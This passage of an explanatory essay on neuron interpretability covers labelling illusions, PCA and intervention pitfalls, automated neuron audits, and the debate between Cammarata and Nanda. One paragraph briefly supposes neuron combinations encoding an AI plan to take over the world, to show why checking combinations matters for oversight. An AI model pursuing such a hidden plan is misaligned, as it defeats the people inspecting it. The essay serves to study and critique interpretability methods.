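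For example, suppose a neuron's activation is $h + m$, where $h$ measures how much a sentence is about history and $m$ how much it is about music. The sentences that activate it most will all be about history in a collection without music, and all about music in a collection without history. Two researchers using these different collections could each find a label that fits their sentences perfectly, and both be wrong about the neuron. Bolukbasi and co-authors attributed the illusion partly to common collections covering only narrow slices of possible English. They recommended testing every interpretation on more than one collection.

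Like neurons, dictionary features can be active on text that doesn't fit their labels, even though they were supposed to have clearer meanings. According to Astral Codex Ten, closer inspection showed that a feature labelled "God" might also be active on vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

In 2023 Dan Friedman and co-authors found that simplifying a network's activations, as a PCA plot does, can give a misleading picture of the network. They trained transformers on controlled tasks, such as closing nested brackets and completing computer code, and simplified their activations with methods such as dimensionality reduction and clustering. They then ran the simplified versions and compared their outputs with those of the original networks. The outputs matched well on familiar kinds of input but less well on new kinds, such as more deeply nested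 brackets. Either version could be right on a new input that the other got wrong.

Dropping a direction that varies little in the data can cause a large error on new inputs, as an example with two activations shows. Suppose the output is $a_1 + a_2$. In the data, $a_1$ is either −10 or 10 and $a_2$ is either −0.1 or 0.1, in all combinations. The first PCA direction is then $a_1$, which accounts for 99.99 per cent of the variation, and dropping $a_2$ changes the output by at most 0.1 in these data. But if a new kind of input produces $a_1 = 0$ and $a_2 = 5$, the original function returns 5 and the simplified version returns 0. The percentage printed beside the axis is calculated only from the data that went into the plot, so we can't use it to predict this error.

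Interventions can also mislead, as Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in the same year. Suppose activation $a_1$ is 1 for one kind of input and −1 for another but has no effect on the output, while $a_2$ affects the output but is 0 for every real input. Someone who suspects that the diagonal direction (1, 1) matters takes an input with activations (1, 0) and replaces its position along the diagonal with that of (−1, 0). The result is (0, −1). The output changes because the intervention made $a_2$ nonzero, even though neither activation makes any difference to the output on real inputs.

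This is less of a worry for the replacement test in Haiku, because its directions came from PCA on averages of real activations, and PCA can't pick up a coordinate that is the same in all of them. For other interventions, we can check whether real inputs ever produce activations like the altered ones.

### Machines that read the plots

Since nobody has time to read millions of plots, researchers increasingly ask language models to do it. In 2023 OpenAI tried this on GPT-2 XL in three steps. First, GPT-4 received pieces of text with one neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short explanation, such as "words about time". GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on other text, using only the explanation. Finally, software compared the predictions with the real activations. The second step matters most, because an explanation that only sounds plausible gives poor predictions.

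Most of the explanations did badly. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that they accounted for more than half the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent. The result helped convince many researchers that single neurons are the wrong thing to look at. One common reason given was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

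Nick Cammarata, who started that project at OpenAI and now works at the startup Goodfire, changed his mind in October 2026. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread its best-known examples and that most neurons can be understood directly, without training a dictionary first. He calls the essay an informal "working hypothesis". He looks at neurons and their connections, follows data through them and uses AI agents to test explanations with many experiments.

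The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as proof that networks combine unrelated things. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a passage where Cammarata looks again at a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and asks what one thing they might have in common. Cammarata concluded almost at once that the neuron detects V shapes. According to the Hindustan Times, it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

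A person can find something in common between almost any two pictures, so the speed of this insight is not evidence for it. The wider range of images is better evidence, and a tuning curve would be a stronger test still. We could draw plain V shapes without any cat or car, vary the angle and the roundness of the tip, and plot the neuron's activation. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a page from a news aggregator, mentions a 30 October revision clarifying that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that the V shape is what they share. The old description of the neuron's behaviour was therefore correct, and the dispute is about whether the things the neuron detects are related.

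In language models, Cammarata explains most apparent mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and acquires related ones. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in them. Here a label led to a surprising prediction that could be checked, but each further step from the original meaning also makes it easier to call any collection of inputs related.

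He also blames InceptionV1's design for the fact that he and his colleagues could interpret almost no neurons in its last layer. He reports that in newer designs of the same size, trained on the same data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

### From 1.7 to 90 per cent

The audits of language models differ in more than their results:

| Audit | What was judged | Standard | Share that met it |
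|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | all 307,200 neurons | a short explanation predicts over half the variation | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | random sample of 500 neurons | one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | neuron poles | one main job, often with related offshoots | about 90% |

The 70 per cent figure comes from the Hindustan Times, which says Cammarata used modern AI tools for this audit. Allowing only for sampling error, the true share is roughly 66 to 74 per cent if we accept his standard. The choice of standard makes a much bigger difference. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on ten tokens about chess, 3 on 300 tokens about unrelated things, and 0 on the remaining 9,690 tokens of a text. The label "chess" fits all of its strongest activations, so someone who looks only at those would say the neuron has one main meaning. But the label accounts for only 27 per cent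 of the variation, and the neuron would fail the test from 2023.

Neurons in newer models can have large negative activations as well as positive ones, and a pole is one end of that range. If every neuron had one meaning at its positive end and an unrelated one at its negative end, every pole would have a single meaning even though no neuron did. Counting poles is reasonable if the network uses the two ends separately, but it raises the percentage. Mowshowitz, who considers the work important, also warns that the increase from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not a like-for-like comparison.

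For Qwen3-32B, Cammarata reports that another 7 per cent or so of poles have two related jobs and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. The model has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, which makes about 3.3 million poles, so between 65,000 and 130,000 are not yet understood. Cammarata calls this audit preliminary. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reported at the time that a technical companion paper was still to come. Without the exact instructions and thresholds, other researchers can't check whether they would classify the poles the same way.

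### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look to him like neurons with several meanings. The chess example shows that this disagreement matters in practice, because an auditor who ignores weak activations can miss most of what a neuron responds to.

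He also worries, the Hindustan Times reports, that explanations of single neurons would be incomplete. A neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The example is meant to be absurd, but combinations are hard to check because there are so many. Even if all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL were correctly labeled, 47 billion pairs would remain. A thousand AI systems that each checked one pair per second would need about a year and a half, and larger combinations would be far too numerous for them to check.

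Nanda had turned away from this goal before the essay appeared. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where they can measure progress directly. By that standard, labels are valuable if they help someone solve such a problem, and the percentage of readable neurons is weak evidence of that.

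Cammarata's essay compares a network to a crossword, where each word filled in constrains the others, and argues that understanding the whole may be easier than understanding selected parts. Researchers could test this by hiding the examples for a few hundred neurons and predicting their meanings from their connections to neurons with known labels. If the predictions were good, people wouldn't need to inspect every pair of neurons separately. Poor predictions would suggest that the labels mostly describe individual neurons and do little to explain how the network works.

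Readable neurons also wouldn't show that superposition is absent. Suppose a layer receives two numbers that represent three features, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, three neurons that are each aligned with one direction compute 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, so only the first feature's neuron is active. Each neuron has a single meaning, although the directions overlap. The input directions of the 6,400 neurons in each GPT-2 XL layer can't all be perpendicular either, because those neurons read from only 1,600 numbers.

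The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes evidence of such overlap from three MIT researchers, who examined the output layers of open models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They found that the tokens' directions overlap, and that the overlap shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the list. This finding is compatible with most neurons being readable. It is harder to reconcile with the broader claim that networks only group related things, but it doesn't refute that claim, because some overlapping tokens may be related.

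### Understanding at second hand

If AI systems look at most of the plots, people will mostly read labels that describe them. Even the labels can be too many to read, since ten million labels of ten words each would take more than three working years at 250 words a minute. In practice, a person would ask a question, and an AI system would summarize the relevant labels.

Labelling errors can add up. If an explanation depends on ten labels, each correct 90 per cent of the time, all ten are correct only 35 per cent of the time, assuming the errors are independent. They may well be related, because a system that writes labels from the strongest activations will tend to miss weak ones in every label. Using the same system to check the labels may not catch this mistake.

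Scoring a label by how well GPT-4 predicts activations from it measures how useful the label is to GPT-4. To test whether the label helps people, we could adapt the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, in which people chose which of two photographs would activate a unit. One group would see only the label, another would see the examples that activate the unit most strongly, and a third would see neither. The pairs should include weak activations and inputs from an unfamiliar collection, because labels are most likely to fail on these.

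Fluent wording is a poor substitute for such a test. A clear plot led one of Kaur and colleagues' participants to accept the false spike at age 38, and a well-written sentence could be just as persuasive. Someone who reads that a classifier "recognises woks by their shape and contents" can't easily tell whether that is true. A reader who is told that noodles count towards "wok", and is shown the plot and photographs behind that claim, can test it by pasting noodles into a picture of a frying pan.
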